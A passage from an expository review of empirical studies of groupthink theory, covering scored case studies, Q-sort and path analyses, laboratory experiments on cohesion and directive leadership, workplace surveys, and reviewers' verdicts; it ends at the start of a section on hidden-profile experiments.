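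According to Aldag and Fuller, Tetlock attributed this failed prediction to his method, arguing that public statements may not reveal differences in how leaders saw their opponents. That is plausible, since American presidents of the period rarely spoke well of communist governments. But the same doubt applies to the two predictions that succeeded. A president who has just sent soldiers to fight has to justify it, and presidents usually do so in simple, patriotic language, whatever they said in private. Tetlock showed that Janis's good and bad decisions differed in something another researcher could measure, but he could not show that the simple language came from how the groups had deliberated.

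Esser and Lindoerfer (1989), in *Groupthink and the space shuttle challenger accident*, used a source closer to the decision. They collected every statement in the presidential commission's report that bore on whether an antecedent, symptom or defect was present. They marked each of the 88 statements, a mixture of testimony, facts and opinions, as evidence for or against groupthink. Statements for groupthink were twice as common, roughly 59 to 29. The ratio rose during the 24 hours before the launch and then stayed high.

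Counting the evidence against groupthink is an improvement, because a reader who hopes to find groupthink can no longer leave that evidence out. But the commission's job was to discover what had gone wrong, so its report would describe many faults whichever theory was right. Esser and Lindoerfer acknowledged this and also that they had no comparison group, which makes it hard to know whether two to one is a high ratio. Aldag and Fuller add that the rise before the launch could just show people converging on a decision, as any group must when a deadline approaches. The report also contained no statements about how cohesive the group was, so the count could not test the condition that Janis put first.

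Esser and Lindoerfer suggested that the overall pattern identifies groupthink, even if some of its elements are missing. This standard is looser than Janis's "practically all the symptoms", and it leaves open how much of the pattern is enough.

### Process defects and outcomes

Janis helped run the first study with a reasonable number of cases. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) examined how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 crises between 1947 and 1973. They scored each crisis for the seven defects, and outside experts rated how it had affected American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more defects tended to end worse on both measures.

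Using separate people to rate the outcomes was sensible, since it stopped a scorer's view of the process from colouring the rating of the result. But knowing the result could still colour a scorer's view of the process, because anyone reading about Vietnam knows how the war went. The study also tested only the last link in Janis's causal chain, between defects in decision-making and poor outcomes. A president who decided alone and in a hurry could show all seven defects without a group being involved.

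The political scientist David Welch (1989) criticized the quality of the data in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*. He examined the missile crisis because it was the best understood and best documented of the 19 cases. He argued that new evidence made the sources behind its score look incomplete, and he questioned both the study's conclusions and its criteria for a good process. Better records were becoming available at the time. Kennedy had secretly taped his advisers' meetings, and Welch and Blight introduced transcripts in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The transcripts are unusually candid because hardly anyone in the room knew about the recorder.

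Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Historians still argue about the crisis. *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a conference paper, rejects Janis's favourable verdict and argues that faulty premises guided Kennedy's advisers throughout.

Changing the score of one crisis out of 19 probably wouldn't remove the trend. Welch's challenge matters more because it suggests that the scores for the other 18, which had thinner records, could also be wrong. Random mistakes in the scores would tend to hide a link between process and outcome, so they can't easily explain why Herek and colleagues found one. Mistakes that depend on the outcome are more worrying because they could create a false link, as when historians admire a president's deliberations because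 he succeeded.

Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow later found a similar link in more recent decisions. Their 2002 paper, *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, covered 31 cases from 1975 to 1993. They wrote rules for coding the decision process, applied them to published case studies, and took outcome scores from a survey of 21 foreign-policy experts. Both the group's structure and its handling of information were related to the outcome. Their 2010 book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, extended the work to 39 cases and added leaders' personalities.

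So the link between process and outcome does not depend on one set of Cold War crises or on Janis's own scoring. But the 2002 study fits poorly with his explanation of that link. Janis thought that members seek agreement because it relieves stress, so groups under more stress should have done worse. In the study, stress and time pressure made very little difference to outcomes or to how well groups handled information.

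### Which antecedents go with groupthink

Schafer and Crichlow had earlier studied what came before the defects in the 19 crises. Their paper, *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), identified five conditions that went with faulty decision-making: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedure, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure toward uniformity. Janis would have called only the first two antecedents. The other three are the headings under which he grouped his eight symptoms. Janis also expected similar backgrounds among the members and a recent failure to matter, but neither correlated with faulty decisions.

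Clark McCauley's 1989 study was smaller, but it compared decisions made with groupthink to decisions made without it. He worked from Janis's descriptions of seven cases, counting the missile crisis as two decisions. He checked each decision for eight antecedents from a list of his own, and judged whether members had privately accepted the group's view or had only gone along with it.

| Decision | Antecedents present, out of 8 | Groupthink? | How members came to agree |
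|---|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | 8 | Yes | Private acceptance |
| Vietnam escalation | 6 | Yes | Outward compliance |
| Missile crisis, military response | 6 | Yes | Private acceptance |
| Bay of Pigs | 5 | Yes | Outward compliance |
| North Korea | 5 | Yes | Private acceptance |
| Missile crisis, blockade | 5 | No | |
| Marshall Plan | 4 | No | |
| Pearl Harbor | 3 | Yes | Private acceptance |

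McCauley's counts don't fit well with either of the two readings of Janis that Turner and Pratkanis distinguish. In the strict reading, groupthink requires every antecedent, and in the additive reading, more antecedents mean more groupthink. But the blockade decision, which Janis considered a model of good decision-making, had as many antecedents as the Bay of Pigs, and Pearl Harbor had fewer than either of the good decisions.

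Cohesion and outside threat were present in all eight decisions, so comparing the good decisions with the bad cannot show whether these factors contribute to bad decisions, just as a study in which everyone smoked could not show whether smoking causes disease.

Setting those two aside leaves six antecedents. They were present 21 times out of a possible 36 in the six groupthink decisions, and 5 times out of a possible 12 in the two good decisions. Without Watergate, the groupthink decisions had exactly half of the possible total, hardly more than the good decisions. McCauley thought the best predictors were insulation, a leader who promotes a solution and members who think alike. Schafer and Crichlow's results agree with his on leadership but not on similar members. Eight decisions are too few to settle that disagreement, especially since Janis wrote all the descriptions.

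### Private acceptance and outward compliance

McCauley also asked whether people in these groups believed what they agreed to. Psychologists call private acceptance of a group's view internalisation, and agreement without private acceptance compliance. The two look the same in the minutes of a meeting, but someone who is only complying can admit to doubts when talking to a friend, writing a diary or filling in an anonymous questionnaire.

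Janis mostly had private acceptance in mind, but several of his symptoms make more sense as compliance. Self-censorship and the illusion of unanimity, for example, both require that someone has unspoken doubts. McCauley concluded that cohesion can produce either acceptance or compliance. He also found signs that compliance was more likely in groups whose members were less alike, perhaps because such people find it harder to persuade each other but can still keep quiet.

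The distinction affects what a group should do about the problem. A secret ballot might have revealed doubts about the Bay of Pigs, but it would be little use if the members had all talked themselves into the plan. They would then need information or criticism from someone outside the group.

McCauley's judgments about particular decisions are probably less reliable than his distinction. Other advisers had the same reason as Schlesinger to recall private doubts after a failure, so memoirs may make compliance look more common than it was.

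### The Q-sort

In 1992, Tetlock, Randall Peterson and three colleagues carried out the most ambitious of these studies, comparing ten decisions. They used Janis's seven original cases and three that he had suggested but not analysed: Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany, the attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran, and Gerald Ford's use of force in 1975 to recover the Mayaguez, an American ship that Cambodian forces had seized.

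They used the Q-sort, which turns a description into numbers. The coder reads an account of a group, then sorts cards that each carry a statement about how a group might behave. The piles run from least to most characteristic of that group, and each must hold a fixed number of cards. *The Group Dynamics Q-Sort in Organizational Research* (Peterson, Owens and Martorana, 1999) describes a version with 100 statements.

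In an invented example with six cards, two must go in the "characteristic" pile (+1), two in the middle (0) and two in the "uncharacteristic" pile (−1). Before reading any history, the researchers sort the cards twice, once as they would expect for a perfect case of groupthink and once for a perfect case of vigilance. Then a coder sorts them to match a historian's account.

| Statement | Ideal groupthink | Ideal vigilance | Historian's account |
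|---|---|---|---|
| The leader states a preference early | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Members keep doubts to themselves | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The group often meets late at night | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Members discuss how to announce the decision | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The group compares several options | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Members seek criticism from outsiders | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Multiplying the account's score by the ideal groupthink score on each line and adding up the results gives 2. Two identical sorts would give 4, so the correlation is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, which means this group resembles groupthink only moderately. The correlation with ideal vigilance is −0.5.

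Each pile holds a fixed number of cards, so a coder who dislikes a president can't mark every unflattering card as characteristic. Every coder also uses the same cards for every group, so the comparisons don't depend on each author's vocabulary. But a sort records only what stands out within one group. Two groups could receive the same sort even if members of one kept quiet far more often than members of the other.

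Tetlock and his colleagues sorted the cards from the point of view taken in their source books and articles. Janis's five groupthink cases correlated with ideal groupthink and his two good cases with ideal vigilance. Watergate looked like the best example of groupthink, as Janis had thought. Appeasement also fitted the groupthink pattern.

The Mayaguez and Iran operations both went badly, but not because of groupthink in the decisions behind them, according to Tetlock's team. *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) quotes the team as writing that the policy-makers had displayed "many more symptoms of vigilance than of groupthink". Choi and Kim sensibly conclude that a good process improves the odds of success but doesn't guarantee it. They compare the Iran mission with Israel's successful hostage rescue at Entebbe in 1976, where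 the difference lay in how the operation went on the day.

These two cases are also the best evidence that the Q-sort measures more than hindsight. If knowing that a group failed were enough to make its decision look like groupthink, both cases should have scored as groupthink.

### The path model

Tetlock's team also used their scores to test Janis's causal chain with a path model. In a path model, the researcher draws arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects. A program then estimates how strongly each variable predicts the one its arrow points to, after allowing for the other arrows.

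The estimates showed strong links from structural and procedural faults to concurrence-seeking, from concurrence-seeking to the symptoms, and from the symptoms to the defects. The links from cohesion and from a stressful situation to concurrence-seeking were weak, so the team proposed a simpler theory that leaves out both factors.

This is probably the best statistical support that the middle of Janis's causal chain has received. But it depends on dropping group cohesion, which Janis considered necessary, so the theory is no longer about the dangers of close-knit groups. The remaining claim is still useful: groups with a domineering leader and no settled procedure tend to agree too soon and decide badly.

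Some of the strong links may also be partly true by definition. Aldag and Fuller point out that a leader who promotes one view and discourages others will almost inevitably leave the group with a poor survey of alternatives. A correlation between the two is then weak evidence about psychology. The program also cannot check the direction of causation. Members who badly want to agree might let the leader dominate and let procedure lapse, which would reverse the first link.

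The weak result for cohesion and stress should be read with similar caution. All ten groups were senior officials and their advisers making grave decisions, so they may not have differed enough in closeness or stress for a link to appear. The result shows that cohesion and stress did little to distinguish these groups from one another, but it is weaker evidence about how such groups differ from a committee of strangers with a trivial problem.

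### Company leadership teams

Nearly all of these cases came from politics. In *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998) instead applied the Q-sort to the leadership of seven very large American companies. They looked at each team twice, once when it was satisfying the groups whose support it needed and once when it was not. This design resembles Janis's comparison of Kennedy's advisers in 1961 and 1962, but with seven pairs instead of one.

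Failing teams made decisions in ways that resembled Janis's ideal type of groupthink, while successful teams resembled his ideal type of vigilance. Both correlations were substantial, but ideal types that the researchers built from other theories matched success and failure better.

Successful teams took risks, were cohesive and had strong, opinionated leaders, all of which Janis would have taken as warning signs. Some failing teams argued so much that they broke into factions, although internal debate is part of Janis's remedy for groupthink.

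The result for leaders is the hardest to reconcile with the political cases, where a directive leader was one of the more consistent predictors of trouble. In *A Directive Leadership Style in Group Decision Making* (1997), Peterson had already argued from Q-sorts of elite and experimental groups that such a style can both help and harm a group's decisions. A chief executive with firm opinions may set a direction that managers can then work out in detail, whereas a president deciding on an invasion may get only one chance to hear objections.

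### Hindsight and cause

Scoring case studies with numbers doesn't remove bias from the accounts being scored. Business writers, for example, tend to call a forceful chief executive decisive when profits rise, but may call the same person a bully when profits fall. A coder who scores both accounts accurately will record a change in leadership style that never happened. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn of a bad outcome infer a bad process, and nearly everyone who wrote about these cases knew the outcome. Historians who published after 1972 could also have read Janis, and may have looked for the behaviour he described.

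Hindsight could inflate the general correlation between bad process and bad outcome, and sorting the cards carefully cannot correct for it. But it does not explain why the Mayaguez and Iran decisions scored as vigilant, or why failing companies looked quarrelsome when writers could just as easily have blamed conformity. A better test would have coders score obscure decisions from minutes or recordings, without knowing how they turned out.

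Even a perfectly measured correlation would not show what caused the bad process. Roderick Kramer argues that in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, Kennedy and Johnson were mainly trying to avoid political losses. A president in that position might announce a preference early, skip the comparison of options and make it clear that objections were unwelcome. His advisers might then keep quiet to protect their careers. A coder would sort many of the cards into the same piles as for groupthink, even though nobody had been trying to preserve group harmony.

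## Laboratory experiments and workplace studies of the model

The scored case studies did not establish whether a domineering leader causes early agreement or results from it. Experimenters can test this by assigning leaders and conditions at random and recording the discussion before anyone knows how the decision will turn out. But the experiments are less realistic, since most of their subjects were students who met for less than an hour to settle an invented problem.

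### Flowers's experiment

Matie Flowers published the first laboratory test of the theory in 1977, and Rajakumar describes its design in *Why Empirical Studies of the Groupthink Model have Failed* (2019). Flowers recruited 120 students at Indiana and Syracuse universities and divided them into 40 groups of three, each with a leader she had trained. The members played school officials who had 30 minutes to decide what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Flowers wanted the problem to resemble Janis's cases on a small scale, so it was urgent, had no obviously correct answer and affected other people's lives. Each role came with some facts that the other members lacked, which let her count how many of the available facts the members shared.

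She varied leadership by giving the leaders different scripts. "Open" leaders withheld their opinions until the others had spoken, invited discussion of every proposal and stressed that all viewpoints mattered. "Closed" leaders announced their preference at the start, did not encourage discussion and stressed the need to agree. She varied cohesion by having some leaders recruit people they knew, while others led strangers. If Janis was right, groups of acquaintances with a closed leader should have done worst.

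Groups with closed leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts than groups with open leaders, but cohesiveness, measured by whether the members knew each other, made almost no difference. Flowers concluded that a revision of the theory might be justified, "one which would eliminate cohesiveness as a critical variable".

A single result like this is weak evidence against a role for cohesion. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. With about 20 groups on each side of the comparison, Flowers had only about a one-in-three chance of meeting that standard if cohesion had an effect of half a standard deviation, which psychologists would consider medium-sized. She also pointed out that the men in Janis's cases had known each other for much longer, both at work and socially. Later studies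 that produced cohesion in other ways are therefore important.

### Cohesion

Five more experiments followed within nine years, by Courtright, Fodor and Smith, Callaway and Esser, Leana, and Moorhead and Montanari.

| Experiment | Groups | What made some groups closer | Effect of cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 1977 | 40 | The leader recruited acquaintances | None |
| Courtright, 1978 | 24 | Members had already talked together and heard that they were compatible | Less disagreement, but only under instructions to limit debate |
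| Fodor and Smith, 1982 | 40 | The best group would win a reward | None |
| Callaway and Esser, 1984 | 32 | Members heard that their personalities matched | None in the original analysis |
| Leana, 1985 | 52 | Members had worked together for a semester | Less self-censorship |
| Moorhead and Montanari, 1986 | 45 | Some existing student teams were closer than others | Less self-censorship, more options considered, dissent more discouraged |

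Courtright asked first-year students at the University of Iowa how the university should recruit new students. He told some groups that time was short and they had to cooperate, told others that arguing is the best way to solve a problem, and gave the rest no advice. Among the groups he told to cooperate, the close ones disagreed less than the others. Courtright thought this showed that Janis's theory was "essentially correct". The result resembles Janis's mechanism, in which members of a friendly group adopt its norms more readily. But it was the only significant result, the solutions did not differ reliably in quality, and the 24 groups were split among six conditions, with about four in each.

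Callaway and Esser asked groups to rank items saved from a fire at sea by their value for survival, and scored each ranking against one made by experts. After finding no effect, they sorted the groups again by how close the members said they felt. In this second analysis, the moderately close groups had made the best decisions. Very close groups without a decision procedure tended to make the worst ones, and they disagreed little and felt very confident.

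Janis would have predicted this pattern, but the second analysis lacked the advantage of random assignment. Members rated their closeness after the discussion, so some groups may have felt close because they had argued very little. A second task, a horse-trading puzzle, did not show the pattern. The researchers thought the puzzle was a poor test because it has one correct answer that quickly becomes obvious.

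Results from groups with a real shared past mostly contradicted Janis's theory. Leana compared groups of students who had done class projects together for a semester with groups she had assembled at random. Each group had to decide which of six employees a business should lay off, and each member had information that the others lacked. Members of the random groups withheld more of it. Leana suggested that people who are comfortable together are more willing to speak their minds, an objection Janis had raised against his own theory and rejected. Her close groups were also used to working together, so practice may explain the difference just as well as affection does.

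Moorhead and Montanari studied teams of business students who had competed in a management simulation for three months. The closer teams reported less self-censorship and considered more alternatives. Reviewers disagree about the result for dissent. Esser reports that close teams discouraged it more, as Janis would expect, whereas Aldag and Fuller report that cohesion had a positive impact on dissent. The variable was a scale of *discouraged* dissent, so it is likely that Esser is right and the result supports Janis.

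Turner and colleagues' later experiments on threat also found less self-censorship in cohesive groups. Three studies have therefore found the opposite of what Janis predicted about self-censorship, which is perhaps the symptom most central to the popular idea of groupthink.

In 1994, Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in a meta-analysis, which has a better chance of detecting a modest effect than any single study. They found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. They did find signs that cohesion might harm decisions in larger groups when it came from members liking each other, rather than from commitment to the task or pride in the group.

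Bernthal and Insko had found something similar in 1993 with 46 groups of three women. They gave the groups made-up test results to make them believe they were good at getting along, good at solving problems, both or neither. Groups that felt united by the task but not by friendship scored lowest on a measure of social confidence related to the illusion of invulnerability and belief in the group's morality. There may therefore be some truth in a narrower version of Janis's claim, that mutual liking carries a risk that shared commitment to a task does not. But nine studies are few to divide by both the kind of cohesion and the size of the group. Bernthal and Insko also measured how members felt rather than how well they decided.

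### Directive leaders

Leadership has stronger experimental support than any other antecedent in the model. In Leana's experiment, groups with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions than groups whose leaders encouraged participation, and they tended to accept whatever the leader proposed. But their members agreed with the decision less in private, so in McCauley's terms they were complying.

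Fodor and Smith chose leaders by a personality measure of how much they wanted power, rather than giving them a script. Groups whose leaders scored high shared fewer facts and considered fewer proposals. In *Testing the groupthink model* (2001), Ahlfinger and Esser found that groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster than groups whose leaders did not. Choosing members who were predisposed to conform made no difference, which suggests that the leader's behaviour mattered more than the members' personalities. In his 1998 review, Esser describes an experiment by Richardson with the same design. It is probably an earlier report of the same data, so counting the two as separate confirmations would be a mistake.

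*Groupthink in decision making* (Kyle, 1980) is useful because its subjects were 192 staff members of government and corporate organisations rather than students. They discussed Canadian immigration and capital punishment in groups of four, while Kyle varied leadership, cohesion and stress. Independent raters judged the discussions from tapes, and experts in immigration and law judged the proposed solutions. The results did not support groupthink theory as a whole, but leadership style had the largest influence on both the groups' atmosphere and the quality of their decision-making. Kyle was only moderately successful in creating the different conditions, which may partly explain the weak results for cohesion and stress.

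Aldag and Fuller object that the leadership finding is close to true by definition, and their objection applies strongly to Flowers's experiment. She told closed leaders not to encourage discussion of every solution, then counted how many solutions came up, so a low count partly shows that the leaders followed their instructions. The objection applies less to Fodor and Smith, who gave no such instructions, and it does not explain why Leana's groups went along with decisions they privately doubted. In Moorhead and Montanari's study, teams with promotional leaders discouraged dissent more and felt surer of their own morality but, contrary to the leadership finding, considered more alternatives.

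It is much less clear that directive leaders cause bad decisions. Turner and Pratkanis list Flowers, Fodor and Smith, and Leana among the experiments that found no harm to performance. But as Esser points out, Flowers never assessed the quality of the decisions, and Leana's layoff problem had no expert answer to compare with the groups' choices. The experiments are therefore good evidence that directive leaders narrow a discussion, but they provide little evidence either way on whether the group then makes a worse decision.

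### Procedures, insulation and stress

Experiments on decision procedures have given mixed results. A year after the survival experiment, Callaway, Marriott and Esser gave some groups guidelines for making decisions, such as exploring all the options, and found no improvement. However, a page of advice is a mild treatment. In 1993 Kameda and Sugimori changed the decision rule and found that groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. They were not testing groupthink theory, but their result fits it fairly well, because a group that must be unanimous cannot finish until everyone agrees.

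Moorhead and Montanari ran the only laboratory study of insulation that Esser found. The insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, as Janis predicted, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often. The researchers measured insulation instead of assigning it, so a team that was losing the simulation may have withdrawn from the others, felt exposed and looked for help. This is very little evidence about a condition that seems so important in the Bay of Pigs case.

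Callaway, Marriott and Esser indirectly tested Janis's idea that agreement relieves stress. They formed 28 groups of people who had scored either high or low on dominance, the tendency to argue, persuade and take charge. They reasoned that dominant people find disagreement less stressful and so have less need to avoid it. The dominant groups were less anxious, disagreed more openly, took longer and made better decisions. This fits the stress explanation, but dominant people might decide better simply because they argue more.

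Gladstein and Reilly put more pressure on their subjects than most experimenters did. Over six days, 24 teams of business students each ran a simulated company. The researchers introduced threatening events, such as natural disasters and terrorism, and halfway through cut the time for each decision from three hours to 45 minutes. When the threat was greater, teams felt more stress and processed less information, but influence did not become concentrated among fewer members. The shorter deadline had no clear effect on how teams handled information.

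### Accountability

Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld (1991) tested accountability as a remedy for groupthink. Their subjects played prison administrators making three decisions about a riot. Some groups expected to answer for the decisions individually, some collectively and some not at all. Accountable groups, especially the individually accountable ones, found it harder to agree. Their members tried more often to influence the outcome, shared influence more evenly and made better, less risky decisions. Only one person rated the quality of the decisions, by comparing them with two experts' answers, so the reliability of the ratings can't be checked.

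A second experiment, by Kroon, van Kreveld and Rabbie in 1992, was less encouraging. Groups ranked six applicants for a business degree, and accountability had the expected effects mainly among men. Accountable groups of men shared influence more evenly than unaccountable ones, but among women the unaccountable groups shared it most evenly. Dividing 44 groups by sex and three accountability conditions leaves only about seven groups in each combination, so the difference between men and women could easily be due to chance. Accountability is a promising remedy, but two experiments with conflicting results are not enough to recommend it with confidence.

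### Measuring the symptoms

One problem is that nobody has a good way to measure most of the symptoms of groupthink. Esser explains that many of them are private beliefs or things people do out of sight. Neither observers nor other group members can see self-censorship, for example, though some questionnaires ask members to judge whether their colleagues are doing it.

The Groupthink Index, a commercial questionnaire, has five questions on each of Janis's eight symptoms. Psychologists check such a test by scoring how consistently people answer the questions about each symptom. A score of 1 is perfect, and about 0.7 is the usual minimum. When Richardson gave the Index to 284 people, the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.46. Moorhead and Montanari's own questionnaire did better, but its questions fell into four clusters instead of eight, so people's answers did not separate the symptoms as Janis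 had.

Noisy measures make a real effect harder to detect, which can reasonably explain some of the null results, but they do not normally reverse its direction.

### Park's test of the whole model

Most experimenters tested two or three antecedents against a few consequences. Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, measured all 24 variables in Janis's model at once. He assigned 256 University of Pittsburgh students to 64 new groups of four. Each group had 50 minutes to work on a problem adapted from a newspaper story about executives at a nuclear energy company, and each role included some unique information. Park advertised a cash incentive for good performance, and combined an analysis of videotaped discussions with the members' own reports.

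He then tested 23 predictions about how individual variables should affect one another. Two effects were significant in the direction Janis predicted. According to Aldag, seven were significant in the opposite direction, which leaves 14 that were not significant.

If none of the 23 relationships existed and the tests were independent, a 5% significance threshold would still yield 23 × 0.05, or 1.15, significant results on average. About half of these, roughly 0.6, would be in the direction Janis predicted. Chance alone would produce two or more results in that direction about 11% of the time, so Park's two confirmations are not good evidence that even those two relationships are real.

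On the same assumptions, the probability of getting seven reversals by luck is about one in a million. If the experiment had been too small or too artificial to produce groupthink, it should have yielded mostly null results, with an occasional chance effect in either direction. Something in these groups seems instead to have worked against the theory's predictions.

However, the tests were not independent, because all 23 used the same groups and many of the variables overlap. A single unexpected tendency could have caused several of the reversals. For example, members who enjoyed working together might have felt united and confident, and also worked harder on the problem. The seven reversals may then be only one or two that Park's method counted several times. That would still count against Janis's theory, but the one-in-a-million figure is far too strong.

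Park's own conclusion was milder than these results suggest. He called Janis's predictions about the four sets of variables "only partially correct", which Aldag thinks is remarkably gentle for such a failure. Park had some grounds for it. According to Rajakumar, the antecedents as a set had their strongest effects on the symptoms, the symptoms on the defects, and the defects on the quality of the decision, which is the order Janis proposed. The antecedents also affected the defects directly, which Janis's model does not predict. But a strong link between two sets does not show that the individual variables in them affect each other in the predicted direction, and most of the individual predictions failed.

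Two limitations are good reasons not to treat Park's study as a refutation. The groups had no history together, so they may have lacked the cohesion that Janis considered necessary, and Rose notes that Park acknowledged their decisions had no real consequences. These limitations could explain why groupthink did not appear, but they do much less to explain the relationships that were opposite to the theory's predictions.

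### Evidence from workplaces

Few researchers have studied the model in ordinary workplaces. In 1982, Manz and Sims described three meetings of self-managing work groups at an American factory. In one, the members discussed moving their shifts earlier in the day. The leader began by saying nobody had objected to the present schedule at the last meeting, although several people had visibly disagreed without speaking. One member argued for the change, and the leader and the majority pressed him to give way. In another meeting, the members of a quality-control group spent most of their time assuring one another that the production workers' complaints were unfair.

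These scenes show that some of the symptoms occur in everyday meetings. But Manz and Sims did not look for the antecedents or the defects, so the meetings do not meet Janis's standard for groupthink. They also had no comparison group to show whether such behaviour did any damage.

Erdem later surveyed 28 teams from seven firms and concluded that a high degree of trust increases the risk of groupthink. This would support Janis's claim about cohesion, but Rose cautions that the survey questions did not correspond to the elements of Janis's model.

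In a more informative 1999 study, Choi and Kim surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations. The members of each team agreed on a crisis they had been through together in the past year, then separately answered questions about how the team had behaved and how well it had done. The questions covered six of the seven defects and six of the eight symptoms, leaving out mindguards and stereotypes of outsiders.

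The six symptoms did not form a single pattern. They split into two clusters that had opposite relationships with almost everything else:

| | Pressure on dissenters, rationalisation, self-censorship | Invulnerability, morality, unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with defects in deciding | 0.44 | −0.41 |
| Correlation with reported performance | −0.19 (not significant) | 0.47 |

The first cluster largely fit Janis's predictions, at least as far as the defects. The second, which Choi and Kim named "group identity", was associated with fewer defects and better results. They suggested that feeling capable, right and united may raise morale and give a team the energy to carry out its decision. They also raised the possibility that this feeling helps in moderation but hurts in excess.

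A person who thinks well of the team may rate it highly on everything. To reduce this bias, Choi and Kim split each team in two and compared one half's account of the symptoms with the other half's account of performance. This helps, but both halves knew how the crisis had ended. Choi and Kim acknowledge that a team that came through well may later remember having been confident and united, regardless of how it felt at the time.

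The survey's questions also could not distinguish illusions from accurate beliefs. The survey measured the illusion of invulnerability by asking whether members were confident that they could produce high-quality solutions, and the illusion of unanimity by asking whether everyone completely agreed with the chosen solution. A capable team that really did agree would score high on both. The finding therefore shows that confident teams reported better results, but not that illusions are good for a team. A survey that found an AI developer's staff confident and in agreement would have the same problem.

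Thirty teams are also too few to give precise estimates. The correlation of 0.47 between group identity and performance is compatible with a true value from about 0.13 to 0.71. The correlation of −0.19 for the first cluster is compatible with a true value from about −0.51 to 0.18, so pressure and self-censorship could have done considerable harm that the study was too small to detect.

The strongest predictor of reported performance, ahead of both clusters, was how much the team had communicated with people outside it and drawn on their resources (a correlation of 0.56). Of the study's findings, this one best fits Janis's warning about insulation, although Choi and Kim measured how teams carried out their decisions as well as how they made them.

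### What the reviewers conclude

The main reviewers cover much the same experiments and broadly agree on the results, but they disagree about what to do with the theory.

Esser thought in 1998 that it was too early to judge the theory. He found 11 laboratory studies, nearly all with different tasks and different ways of creating the antecedents. He trusted the results on leadership because they recurred despite these differences, but the variety also meant that nobody had properly tested most of the other antecedents. He concluded that research on groupthink was "alive and well" because it had generated testable ideas, but said that it had not validated the theory.

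Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in 25 years. They report that studies rarely find the full set of effects, few experiments produce the bad decisions that are supposed to be the hallmark of groupthink, and no research has confirmed the whole causal sequence. They also point out that when an experiment fails to produce groupthink, either the theory is wrong or the experiment did not create the right conditions, and the theory is too loosely specified to give researchers much help in telling which. They preferred to reformulate the theory rather than abandon it, but they warned against teaching it as established fact.

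In 1993, Aldag and Fuller wrote that no study had tested the full model and that none had obtained results entirely consistent with it, but they still credited Janis with stimulating useful research. By 1998 they were describing "a quarter century virtually devoid of support", and in 2022 Aldag wrote that nothing had changed that conclusion. He thinks the theory persists because of faith, hindsight and good stories, and that its supporters alter it to fit each new result.

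Aldag and Fuller have the better case on whether the evidence supports the full sequence Janis described, which starts with cohesion. Esser's position is more reasonable for the separate parts. But the best-supported part, the effect of directive leaders on discussion, can be explained without Janis's theory. People may go along with a leader to please him, to avoid trouble or to end the meeting sooner.

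Defenders reply that the experiments never produced groupthink. Rajakumar argues that the people in Janis's cases had built their ties over years, and that telling students they are a good match cannot create comparable ties. A student group's decision about an imaginary teacher also has little consequence. Aldag and Fuller concede much of this, since they too consider it problematic to study groupthink with students. A more realistic experiment, such as putting a cabinet through an invented war, would be unethical.

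The reply is a good reason to doubt that the experiments refute Janis, but it fits poorly with the studies that came closest to what he described. Rajakumar thinks that the teams studied by Leana and by Moorhead and Montanari, which had worked together for months, gave the theory somewhat stronger support than the other groups did. But their results on self-censorship went against the theory, because members of the closer teams held back less. The effect may reverse after several years together, or when careers and lives are at stake, but no experiment has shown this. If only long-standing groups in real crises count as tests, the case for the theory again depends on histories written by people who knew how things turned out.

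The lack of real stakes is less of a problem for the finding on leaders. Flowers suspected that Janis had overlooked how much power a leader holds over the group's members. The leaders in her experiment worked from a script, had half an hour, and had no say over anyone's career, but they still narrowed the discussion. A chief executive who decides on promotions could probably narrow it more easily.

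## Experiments on information that groups fail to share

Flowers's leaders narrowed the discussion by discouraging it, but a group can also miss the best option when its leader welcomes every contribution and nobody fears a quarrel. Members tend to talk about facts that they all already know, so a fact that only one person knows may never affect the decision. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on this problem since the 1980s. The groups in these experiments look much like the ones Janis described, because they agree early and overlook evidence against their choice, but most have no directive leader, outside threat or close ties.

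### A worked example

Three people have to choose between options A and B. Ten equally important facts bear on the choice, six in favour of A and four in favour of B. All three know the four facts for B. Each also knows two facts for A that the others don't.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Better option on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| Second member | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
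| Third member | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| All three together | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | A |

Each member sees four facts favouring B and two favouring A, so each prefers B. If they voted immediately, they would choose B unanimously, and each vote would be sensible given what that person knew. But their pooled facts favour A by six to four.

Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. They call a fact shared if every member knows it before the discussion, and unshared if only one member does.

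The trouble comes from how the facts are distributed. Suppose instead that everyone knew three of the facts for A and one of the facts for B, and that each member alone knew one more fact on each side. There would still be six facts for A and four for B, but each member would know four for A and two for B, so the group could choose correctly without any discussion. In the original version, each member lacks four of the facts for A. She has to learn at least three of them before A looks better to her, since two would only make the options equal.

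### Stasser and Titus's experiment

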